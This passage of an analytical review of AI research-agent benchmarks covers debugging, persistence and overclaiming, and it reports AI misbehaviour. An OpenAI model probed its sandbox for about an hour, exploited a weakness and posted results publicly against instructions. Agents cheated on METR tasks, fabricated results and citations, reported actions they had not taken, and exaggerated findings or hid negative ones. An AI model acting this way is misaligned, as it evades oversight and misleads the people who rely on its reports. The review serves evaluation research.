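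METR's randomized pilot suggests how much these gains help a person. Participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. The group using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as the group using Opus 4.6, matching its eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated RE-Bench, so agents kept improving at this kind of engineering after the benchmark could no longer measure the gains. METR counted hours of active human work, and participants could correct the model or suggest ideas, so the pilot cannot show how much of the speedup came from better debugging. METR released the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main publications.

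### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives the code and data from a paper in computer science, social science or medicine, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Each paper's results were confirmed by hand to be reproducible, so the difficulty lies mostly in getting someone else's code to run, often despite missing files, old package versions and sparse instructions. When the benchmark was built in 2024, the best agent scored about 20%.

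In late November 2025, the team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, their own scaffold, which was lower than the 51% that the older Opus 4.1 had achieved. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. After three days of checking, they reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the change of scaffold alone raised the score from 42% to 78%.

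Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. To allow for rounding and random variation, the team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to cover most further runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected an answer that differed only in its last decimal places. Other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable readings of them. The team reviewed the answers by hand and accepted eight that the grader had marked wrong. They also dropped one task because the dataset it needed was no longer online. These changes brought the score to 95%.

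Opus 4.5 appeared to fail 58% of the time in the first result, but about 36 of those percentage points came from the scaffold and 17 from the grading. The remaining 5 or so, which may be due to the model itself, come from two tasks in which the agent could not resolve conflicts between software packages or identify the right results.

The scaffold did not help every model equally. These are the scores before the grading corrections:

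| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The newer Opus did worse than the older one in CORE-Agent but far better in Claude Code. This makes model generations hard to compare, because giving both models the same scaffold is normally fair, and the team had built CORE-Agent for that purpose. The team did not know why the results differed. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

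A better rule might be to give each model the best scaffold anyone has found for it, but this would favor current models, because developers put far more effort into scaffolds for them than for old ones. An older model's low score could then partly reflect that nobody went back to build it a better scaffold. A failure that appears with only one scaffold is weak evidence of a model's limits, much weaker than a success is of its abilities.

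Similar doubts apply less to the 20% from 2024. Grading mistakes of this kind mattered little then, because agents that couldn't get the code to run produced no answer to misgrade. The team discovered many of the errors only once agents were good enough to solve tasks in slightly unexpected ways. The 2024 scaffolds may have held the models back, but they probably don't account for most of the gap between 20% and 95%.

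CORE-Bench is still easier than reproducing a paper in practice. The team left out code that took longer than 45 minutes to run, and the questions covered selected results instead of the whole paper. They planned to move on to a second, private set of papers, and then to papers from outside the benchmark. PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate a paper by writing the code themselves, would be more demanding, but OpenAI did not include it in the AI research tests in Astra's system card.

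### MLE-bench

*MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent prepares the data, trains models and submits a file of predictions. An agent's main score is the share of competitions in which its predictions would have earned at least a bronze medal against the original entrants. The comparison is approximate because Kaggle does not release its hidden test data, so the benchmark uses part of the public data instead.

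The best setup at release, o1-preview with AIDE, earned a medal in about 17% of the competitions. *MLE-Bench* has a public leaderboard that traces what happened next:

| Scaffold and model | Date | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | October 2024 | 9% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 17% |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | May 2025 | 22% |
| Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 44% |
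| Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 60% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61% |

Much of this came from the scaffold. With the same model and the same 24-hour limit, the second version of Famou-Agent scored 16 points higher than the first had 11 weeks earlier. A newer scaffold also raised o1-preview's score, but only to 22%, so better software alone did not bring a 2024 model close to the 2026 scores. Even on the hardest competitions, the best score rose from 12% to 42%, excluding entries whose developers declared that they had used leaked test answers.

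Disarray, an ensemble of four models, holds the top score of 78%, but its developers noted that it used leaked test answers. The benchmark's maintainers list four competitions in which the files given to agents reveal the answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one, agents predict whether someone on an internet forum will be given a free pizza, and one field in the data contains the name of the person who gave it. These four competitions make up only about 5% of the benchmark, and Disarray leads the best entry without a declared leak by 16 points, so most of its lead comes from something else unless the maintainers have missed other leaks. The column on leaks relies on developers to report them, and it covers only entries after April 2025.

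MLE-bench is a rough test of debugging. An agent that cannot get its code to run earns no medals, so the rise from 17% to 61% requires far fewer failures like those that stopped The AI Scientist. But medals also depend on modeling skill, and scaffolds such as AIDE can abandon a broken program and try another version without finding the bug. The benchmark has also begun to saturate. For Astra, OpenAI used a revised set of 72 problems with newer competitions and let the agent check its score on the test data up to three times. It graded solutions by their rank among strong solutions, so the results are not comparable with the older ones. OpenAI described the revised version as more informative than the original but already closer to saturation.

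### Real bugs at OpenAI

The Astra system card also contains the most direct recent test of research debugging. The test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers between hours and days to fix. Astra, released in September 2026, solved 32 of them (78%). OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score was below the level it treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, and it concluded that research debugging was not fully solved.

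This result can be compared with the British institute's test in late 2024, when the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 10% of attempts at a bug that would take an expert one or two hours. The two tests used different bugs, scaffolds and budgets, which would normally make the comparison weak. But the newer bugs had taken people at least as long to fix, and many had taken far longer, so easier bugs are unlikely to explain the improvement. Astra may have had some advantage from being trained at the company whose code it was fixing, and nobody outside OpenAI can check this by rerunning the test on older models or other companies' models.

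OpenAI gives one overall score and does not separate crashes from experiments that ran but gave wrong results. Its description suggests that both are included, as it mentions searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying the likely causes of failures. In either case, a researcher had already found that something was wrong, and the agent had to explain and fix it. That is often the harder part of debugging, because the cause can be far from the symptom, but the agent did not have to notice the problem, which is the step where the e-fold experiment went wrong.

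Six tasks in the same evaluation come closer to testing that step. The model has to rediscover a problem that OpenAI's researchers had found in real experiments, either misbehavior by an AI model or a badly built training environment, without being told what to look for. The design is promising, but OpenAI does not give a separate result for these six tasks.

### Errors that no message reveals

The clearest data on how visible and hidden errors compare come from outside research. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested 14 models on 161 "General" tasks, such as sorting email or coordinating records across several office services. These belong to a larger set of 300, which also covers long dialogues and work with images and video. All the models used the same scaffold, and each attempted every General task three times. The researchers later ran three newer models on the same 161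 tasks and compared them with their predecessors:

| Older and newer model | Solved at least once in three tries | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 81% → 91% | 71% → 75% |
| GLM 5 Turbo and GLM 5.2 | 74% → 83% | 57% → 66% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% → 84% | 60% → 63% |

With each new model, the share of tasks solved at least once rose more than the share solved every time, which rose by only 2.7 to 8.7 points. Best-of-three scoring would therefore make the progress look larger than it is in a typical run.

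Ye and colleagues then looked at why models failed. They read 100 failed runs, agreed on eight types of failure, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign one type to each of the 648 cases in which a model had failed a task all three times:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied | 21.9% |
| Gave a tool a wrong value, such as the wrong record or recipient | 17.6% |
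| Followed the right procedure but left out required content | 17.6% |
| Misunderstood the instructions | 15.6% |
| Stopped with required steps not attempted | 14.2% |
| Met a tool error and never got past it | 8.2% |
| Reported an action it had not taken | 2.5% |
| Chose a tool that could not do the job | 2.5% |

Only 8.2% of the failures resembled a crash that the agent could not fix, and choosing the wrong tool was rarer still. In 55% of the failures, the agent worked from data it had not read, a wrong value or a misread instruction, and these mistakes need not produce an error message.

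These shares have three limitations. They come from a single count of models from roughly the same period, so they can't show that tool errors used to be more common. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labeled the failures, was also one of the 14 models being evaluated. Weaker models also dominate the sample. Based on the published success rates, one open-weight model, Nemotron 3 Super, accounts for about a sixth of the failures, while Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together account for only a fifth.

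The tools also worked normally during these runs, so the agents had fewer errors to get stuck on. In a separate experiment with three models, Ye and colleagues made calls to the services fail at random, either by returning an error or by stalling for a few seconds. Even when 60% of calls failed, the models solved nearly as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they did without the failures. The share of tasks they solved on all three attempts fell by up to 24 percentage points. Opus 4.6 was the most resilient, and its share fell from 71% to 57%. Agents of this generation can usually get past a visible error, though not every time.

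Retrying does not help when the information itself is faulty. Some of the tasks contain faults that produce no error, such as contradictory or outdated records, and the agent earns credit for noticing them. In one, a user's VPN will not connect, and the help pages include an article on installing a program that, according to a second article, the company is replacing. Only two of the 14 models passed all three attempts. In another, several items on a to-do list are due on days when the calendar is already full, which the agent can notice only by comparing the two. No model passed any attempt.

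The models did much better on a task in which a scheduled report had failed because the disk was full. The disk had filled because someone had switched off a cleanup job by mistake, and a help page connected the two. Ten of the 14 models passed all three attempts. These are only three tasks, and they differ in other ways, but the one most models handled was the one where something had visibly broken.

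Many bugs in machine learning code don't cause an error. If a script attaches some labels to the wrong examples, training still finishes, with a slightly worse loss than it should have. An agent trying to beat a known score may find the mistake because its result is disappointing. In a new experiment, it has no such score to compare against, so the worse result looks like a finding.

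## Do newer agents keep working until the problem is solved?

An agent that can fix its bugs may still fail because it does not keep going. Persistence takes three abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. It has to stay coherent over a long run, remembering what it has done and building on it. It has to keep working when it could submit. And it has to use its time and money well. For example, an agent that waits eight hours for a training job that has already crashed is wasting time, even though it hasn't quit.

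### Staying coherent over a long run

The best evidence on coherence comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR and launched in June 2026. The agent has to rebuild a command-line program from scratch, without its source code or internet access. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. To solve a task, the agent's program must exactly match the original's output on every test, including hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. Epoch AI scores the new program on a separate system that does not contain the original, so an agent cannot pass by having its program call the original.

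Claude Opus 4.7, a successor to Opus 4.6, which nearly saturated RE-Bench, rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for handling evolutionary trees. It worked for 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The task is still not strictly solved, because the best versions pass 2,000 of the 2,001 tests.

A run on one of the largest programs went on for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that no model had solved any task in the largest size category, so the run is better evidence of persistence than of success. According to benchmark results quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Models did worst on ruff, a tool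 that checks and formats Python code.

At launch, the solve rate was 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to Epoch AI, the leading models of a year earlier scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Gemini was barely ahead of those models, so the gain depends on the developer as well as the date. Models that fail usually still pass at least 90% of the tests.

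MirrorCode is an easier test of persistence than research would be, because the original program and the visible tests always show the agent what remains to be done. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also argued that most of the programs are collections of standalone functions with little structure joining them, so one long project is really many short ones. This is a good objection to treating the 14 hours as one continuous stretch of planning, but it doesn't explain why models from a year earlier, given the same divisible tasks, could complete only the simple ones.

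The models have probably also seen the open-source originals during training. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they did show signs of having memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of the results.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June reached a similar view from a wider set of tests, drawing on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that when progress is easy to verify, agents can complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding programs, finding security holes and optimizing code. The agents were significantly weaker on tasks that needed strategic judgment. METR also found that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on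 its long tasks, which is why MirrorCode's separate scoring matters.

Software tasks are harder for agents when each step builds on their earlier work. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) gave nine frontier models 69 software tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that would each take hours. Every request starts from the code that the agent wrote for the earlier ones, so a poor early decision stays in the project. The best model solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. If solving a task means passing every step, these low scores don't imply that agents fail most steps. An agent that gets each step right 85% of the time will finish a ten-step chain only about one time in five.

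*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) found the same gap between getting the parts right and getting the whole right at Replit, a platform where people build software by sending an agent one request after another. Nine models built 17 web products over 241 requests, and a second agent used a browser to run 544 test plans on the finished products, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If failures were independent, a 2% failure rate would leave only about 52% of builds fully working, so small errors are enough to spoil a third of the products even if the agents never lose track of the task.

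Catasta also compared three successive releases of one model family on the products that Replit made public. The share of builds that passed every plan rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The tasks and grading stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a recent generation of agents handles long software projects far better than the one before it.

### Research tasks with a deadline

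None of these projects is research, because someone has already decided what the finished product should do. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested persistence on tasks where the agent has to come up with the method itself. They started from 1,387 papers that had won recognition at major conferences in 2025, cut these to 90 with a language model and some rules, and chose five by hand. For each paper, the agent receives the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines, which are the earlier methods the paper set out to beat, but not the paper's own method. It has to invent a method that beats the strongest baseline.

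The five tasks are teaching a model new categories without it forgetting old ones (continual learning), splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images to captions when the queries change, explaining the predictions of time-series models, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning. They contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets, and each task has one main sub-task. The agent can run the grader at any time.

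GPT-5, in a simple scaffold, attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in 1 of the 15 runs and produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on time-series explanation, which had two measures. The agent's method beat the published one by a wide margin on one measure and fell below the supplied baseline on the other, but it came out ahead on average.

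Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, each with 24 hours and $20. The scores below are percentages of the published method's score on the main sub-task. The baseline column is calculated from the baseline scores they report.

| Task | Supplied baseline | GPT-5, average of three | GPT-5, best of three | GPT-5.2-Codex | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
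| Continual learning | 98.8 | 40.3 | 94.3 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Materials text | 98.6 | 16.5 | 49.4 | 49.0 | no valid result |
| Images and captions | 97.6 | 62.6 | 96.3 | 96.6 | no valid result |
| Time series | 96.0 | 63.5 | 107.2 | 17.1 | no valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 14.1 | 34.3 | 49.7 | 21.7 |
| Average | 94.8 | 39.4 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 24.0 |

Neither newer agent beat a baseline on any task, although Opus 4.5 came very close on continual learning. An agent that only ran the supplied baselines and submitted the results would have averaged about 95, far higher than any of the three agents.

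The newer agents got further through the work. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks and Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%, but they had twice the time and money, so not all of the gain comes from persistence. Finishing the work also didn't guarantee a good result. GPT-5.2-Codex completed every time-series sub-task but scored 17.1 on the main one. Garikaparthi and colleagues threw out Opus 4.5's result for images and captions because it combined scores from two incompatible settings.

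They read the logs of more than 35 runs and describe several recurring faults. One is impatience, meaning that an agent that has found one approach that runs keeps patching it instead of trying another. In a few runs, the models' output also mentioned taking risks to meet the time limit. The agents managed time poorly, starting expensive training before checking that the code was right, leaving too little time for grading and controlled comparisons, and underusing the GPU. On long runs, the agents made more wrong tool calls, and the summaries meant to keep a run within the model's memory tended to lose important details.

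GPT-5 took 99 minutes on average to make its first attempt at the main sub-task. The average was 14 minutes for reinforcement learning, where its scores were lowest, and 252 minutes for time series, where it had its one success. Five tasks are too few to show that taking longer led to better results, but the pattern fits the logs of the successful run, in which the agent tracked its results, changed one thing at a time and recovered from errors without repeating itself.

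The worst waste of time was in a Claude Code run on continual learning. A training job had crashed, and its log stopped updating at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13 the agent checked the log at least six times and found the same timestamp and file size each time. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck but decided that the computer might be holding back the output, and kept waiting. In another run, the same scaffold and model tried to clean up duplicate processes with a command that would have killed every Python process on the machine, including the agent.

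### What more time and better information bought

Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the GPT-5 agent's best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10 to find out what the agent lacked. The results did not improve. Scores had mostly leveled off after about nine hours, and the agent spent the extra time on retries and repeats of similar experiments.

In a second test, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the published method's main idea. The agent completed more sub-tasks (56.2%), and its average score on the main sub-task rose to 53, but it still didn't beat any baseline. On the reinforcement learning task, it described the method correctly and set out to build it, but the part meant to generate training data never produced any. The final score was 71, against 4,101 for the published method. The researchers concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger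 obstacle than having one.

They also let the agent run several experiments in parallel, which should have helped with a 12-hour deadline, but its average score fell to 13. On the reinforcement learning task it launched three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed without good reason that the jobs had failed, and canceled all three after 52 minutes. Neither this agent nor the one that waited hours for a dead job could tell whether its jobs were running, and waiting longer or giving up sooner would not have fixed that.

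The agents of 2026 may be better at this, but nobody appears to have published a run on the same tasks with a later model. Garikaparthi and colleagues' ResearchGym leaderboard listed only these three agents as of May 2026. ResearchGym therefore covers in detail only models released between August 2025 and the turn of the year, and evidence about later models has to come from other tests.

### Using the time limit in late 2026

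The most informative of these is *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks such as designing aircraft and buildings, training models and laying out pages. It tested six models at 1/128 to 1/2 of each task's normal time limit and compared the results with runs at the full limit.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all the time they were given at every limit. They ran commands in the background so they could keep working while they waited for results, a skill GPT-5 lacked in the parallel runs on ResearchGym. GLM-5.3 used most of its time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used a smaller share as the limit grew. Both gained only about 11 points from the shortest limit to the full one, which was 128 times longer. Anthropic's Opus stopped early, often finishing after about an hour when it had four hours for aircraft design.

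*OWE-Bench* also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones, keeping the shorter attempt that scored best during development. The long attempt did better by 13 points on model training and by 7 to 8 points on the building and aircraft designs, and tied on page layout and gap-filling. On RE-Bench in 2024, starting over every half hour had been the better strategy. The tasks and time limits differ, so the comparison is loose, but by November 2026 agents gained more from continuing an attempt than from starting a new one, at least on tasks with a score.

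Agents in 2024 often submitted too early, but some now keep going when they should stop. Clark describes a July report from OpenAI about an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted its submission publicly. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and said that the persistence that lets it pursue a goal through repeated attempts can also lead it to exploit weaknesses in its environment.

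### Why an agent stops early

An agent may stop early because it has nothing useful left to try, because its training rewarded it for wrapping up, or because its instructions didn't say how much work the user wanted. In each case, the agent submits with much of its budget unused, so the only way to tell these causes apart is to change the conditions and see what the agent does.

If a model has reached the limit of its ability, making it continue should not raise its score. The results of the extra 12 hours on ResearchGym fit this explanation, but Garikaparthi and colleagues extended only the best run on each task, which was the least likely to have ended too soon. Extending the worst runs would have been a fairer test of whether GPT-5 quit early. Unclear instructions are a poor explanation for these results, since the agent had a list of the scores to beat and could run the grader at any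 time.

Opus on *OWE-Bench* is a different case. It stopped sooner with a four-hour limit than with a longer one, though it reached neither limit, so the only difference was the number in its instructions. It read the deadline early in the run and paced its work to fit. Opus could have worked longer, so inability cannot be the whole reason it stopped. Treating a deadline as a hint about how much effort the user expects is fairly sensible, and a person might do the same.

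But the instructions don't explain everything either. GPT-6 Astra had limits on the same tasks and used them in full, while Opus left most of its four hours unused. This difference between two developers' models suggests that training plays a part. A company has some reason to train a coding agent to finish promptly, because customers wait for the results and pay for the tokens, but outsiders can't see whether Anthropic's training rewards this. The scaffold could also contribute if it handles long waits or background commands differently.

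A cleaner experiment would restart runs that ended early from the point of submission, with only a request to continue. If the score rises, the agent had useful work left and stopped out of habit or because it misjudged what the user wanted. If the agent keeps working and its score stays flat, it had run out of ability. Repeating the runs with an explicit rule at the start to work until the limit would help separate habit from misunderstanding, since the rule should correct a misunderstanding but might not change a habit. The American AI Safety Institute tried a crude version of the first step in 2024, when it blocked early submissions. Tracing a habit to a particular stage of training would require versions of the same model from before and after that stage, which only its developer has.

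*AgentTime* (2026) removes the time limits from existing benchmarks and tests whether agents can estimate how long they will take and follow instructions about how long to work. The main experiments use Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each in its developer's scaffold. Some of the tasks come from a benchmark with many programs that no current agent can complete, so an agent that stops on these tasks still has work left to do.

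Two others come from a revised version of *PostTrainBench* (2026), which gives an agent a base language model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test by training it further, with no starting code or data. This suits the question well because there is almost always room to raise the score a little more, and the score shows how much each extra hour helped. On an open-ended task, it would be much harder to tell whether an agent that stopped after two hours had given up or had finished.

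## Do newer agents still claim more than they found?

When a task has no automatic score, people depend on the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead them in two ways. The agent may make a false report, such as describing an experiment it never ran or giving a number that no program produced. Or it may draw an inflated conclusion from real work that does not support it. The AI Scientist did both in 2024, inventing some numbers and calling an algorithm energy-efficient because of a one-second difference.

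By 2026 the strongest models rarely invented results, but most of the research papers that agents wrote still contained inflated conclusions. These are harder to catch than false reports, which contradict the code or the logs. An inflated conclusion can agree with every number in the logs, so catching it takes someone who understands what the experiment could show.

### Invented results in 2025

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) turned workshop descriptions from three large machine learning conferences into 201 open-ended research tasks, one of which is about building trust in language models. For each task, the agent has to find an idea within the topic, write a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. To keep the work manageable, they tested the experiment step on only ten tasks, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

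In 8 of the 10 papers, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiments described. The logs show that this tended to happen when the code crashed or a piece of software would not install. The agent then generated plausible results and carried on. It did this even when its instructions told it not to fabricate anything, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation.

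Reviewers could spot some of the invented results from the papers. One human reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper gave 0.65. The model judge, a pair of language models that could also read the code and logs, found more cases than the human reviewers, who mostly worked from the papers.

Chen and colleagues also ran AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana AI's 2024 system, on the same ten tasks. Two language models flagged errors in the papers, and people checked them. Almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers contained faked results and described methods that the code did not implement. Each fault also appeared in more than half of the papers from Chen and colleagues' own system, and half of that system's papers cited work that the checkers found to be wrong or nonexistent.

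The counts of invented results come from only ten tasks, but they are more trustworthy than the quality scores that Chen and colleagues published beside them. The two judge models disagreed about which system was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 out of 10 and the team's own system 2.2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave AI Scientist-v2 3.5 and the team's system 5.7. The counts don't depend on a judge's taste, because anyone can check a paper against its code.

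### Declaring success over a failed experiment

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the papers. Three of the attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

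Trehan and Chopra identified six recurring failures:

- falling back on tools and datasets that were common in the training data, even against instructions
- simplifying the method when it became hard to carry out
- losing track of earlier decisions
- declaring success despite obvious failure
- knowing too little about the field
- showing poor judgment in the design of experiments

In one example of false success, the agent claimed that it had validated its hypothesis and that its method matched the baseline. The problems behind such claims included a baseline that scored less than a tenth of its published result and an error of exactly zero caused by a dummy reward signal. Unlike in most of the MLR-Bench cases, a program had run and produced numbers, but the agent misinterpreted them.

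Agents can also overclaim when they simplify a method. In one project on world models, which predict how an environment will change, the plan was to combine two published methods and train them together. After completing 1% of the training steps, the agent ran into limits on its computing time. It rewrote the training script around a simpler, standard method and described the change as far more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. That description made the project sound improved, but the agent had dropped the idea it was supposed to test.

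The accepted paper is weak evidence of how the agents report results on their own, because people edited it with Claude Code in two rounds, the second meant to tone down overoptimistic claims. It also reported a negative result, about a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The study shows that agents built on models from mid-2025 declared success when they had failed, but it covers only four attempts and doesn't count how often each failure occurred, so it can't show whether they did this less often than older agents.

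### AutoResearchEval

The largest count of overclaiming so far comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026). They built a benchmark, AutoResearchEval, from 100 published papers in seven scientific fields, selected from an initial 5,878. For each paper, the agent learns what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but not the method or the result. Thirty of the tasks come with a score that the agent can try to improve, and the other 70 are open-ended.

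The agent works alone for up to four hours. It forms a hypothesis, searches the literature, runs experiments, analyzes the results, writes a paper and reviews it. Fei and colleagues ran each task once with each of eight model-scaffold pairs, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

Without a preset list of failures, experts read complete runs, noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes until further reading produced no new types. They found 45 failure patterns with four root causes: claims that the code or data do not support, shallow thinking, shortcuts and misleading reporting, and engineering faults.

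A model judge then applied the list to all 800 runs. The judge was Claude Opus 5 working as an agent, able to open every file from a run and to recompute suspicious numbers. To test it, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with those of three experts on 50 runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's κ with the experts was 0.75, while the experts' κ with one another was 0.85 after five rounds of discussion. A language model that read only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53. The experts agreed with 85% of the patterns the judge reported, and the judge found 81% of the patterns they had marked.

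This is good agreement for such difficult labels, but Fei and colleagues published only overall figures, so the judge's accuracy on overclaiming is unknown. They also used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions, so agreement may be lower on new runs.

The judge recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 of the 45 patterns in an average run. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent noticed a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the paper without fixing it. In 78.1% of runs, it exaggerated its findings or hid negative results. Overclaiming also includes several other patterns, such as conclusions that do not follow from the experiment (77.5%) and code that differs from the method in the paper (72.1%).

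One run shows how an agent can notice a flaw and still publish the claim. The agent was testing whether a small, interpretable model could forecast the heating and cooling load of buildings as well as a deep neural network. It reported that the small model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was correct, but the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R², a measure on which 0 means no better than always guessing the average, was 0.076, and the agent had noted that values above 0.6 were typical. In its review, the agent called the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could easily have retrained the network, but it left the review at the end of the paper and kept the 22.4% in the abstract.

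### Stronger and weaker models

Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, so the number of runs with a given pattern is also a percentage. These are five of the eight models, with the average for all eight:

| Failure pattern | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.7 Max | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated findings or hid negative results | 86 | 77 | 80 | 69 | 88 | 78.1 |
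| Drew a conclusion the experiment did not support | 80 | 75 | 77 | 73 | 81 | 77.5 |
| Noticed a serious flaw but did not fix it | 84 | 82 | 92 | 87 | 60 | 82.5 |
| Tested an idea in a way that could not fail | 65 | 68 | 69 | 66 | 74 | 69.0 |
| Described a method the code did not follow | 63 | 74 | 87 | 54 | 72 | 72.1 |
| Made claims that no code or log could back up | 49 | 46 | 77 | 66 | 66 | 60.5 |
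| Invented citations or experimental steps | 14 | 27 | 44 | 66 | 58 | 39.0 |
| Invented results | 3 | 3 | 36 | 6 | 23 | 15.6 |

With 100 runs per model, a gap of less than about 12 points could easily be due to chance. Most differences in the first two rows are that small, and the larger ones do not favor the stronger models. Opus 4.8 exaggerated in 86 runs, more than any other model except Gemini 3.5 Flash. But it invented results in only 3 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen 3.7 Max, and it invented citations or steps less often than any other model.

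Fei and colleagues found claims that no code or log could back up in 46 to 77 runs, depending on the system, though they described the rate as nearly the same in every system. Better models seem to make fewer errors that a comparison with the files would expose, but hardly fewer errors of interpretation.

Some agents had low numbers for reasons other than honesty. GPT-5 mini exaggerated least, but it gave up early in 44 runs, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8, so it often had less to exaggerate. Gemini 3.5 Flash left fewer known flaws uncorrected, probably because it noticed fewer. The judge called its self-review superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8.

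The table compares current models, mostly from 2026, and includes none from 2024, so it can't directly show change over time. In MLR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet presented invented or placeholder results in 8 of 10 papers, but that 80% isn't comparable to the 3% for a newer Anthropic model because the tasks and definitions were different. MLR-Bench counted papers whose results came from synthetic data, whereas AutoResearchEval classifies many such papers under tests that could not fail, a pattern that the judge found in 65 of Opus 4.8's runs.

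Claude Sonnet 5, for example, studied whether private buyers or cooperatives include more small farmers by writing a simulation with 400 farmers. It gave the cooperatives more reliable payments (0.90 against 0.72) and more stable contracts, and the cooperatives came out ahead. The agent disclosed all of this and wrote in its own review that its assumptions had mechanically produced the gap. Admitting that data is made up is more honest than presenting it as a real experiment, and much less likely to fool readers, but the paper still contains no more evidence about real farmers than an invented result would.

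### Did the judge find too much?

The 78.1% and 82.5% are probably too high, because Fei and colleagues told the judge to find 25 to 40 separate problems in a typical run. A checking program normally rejected any analysis that didn't list at least 28, including at least three about the writing and three about the self-review. The judge then had to try again and list at least five more than before. These minimums were lower for runs that offered little to analyze, such as those that crashed at the start.

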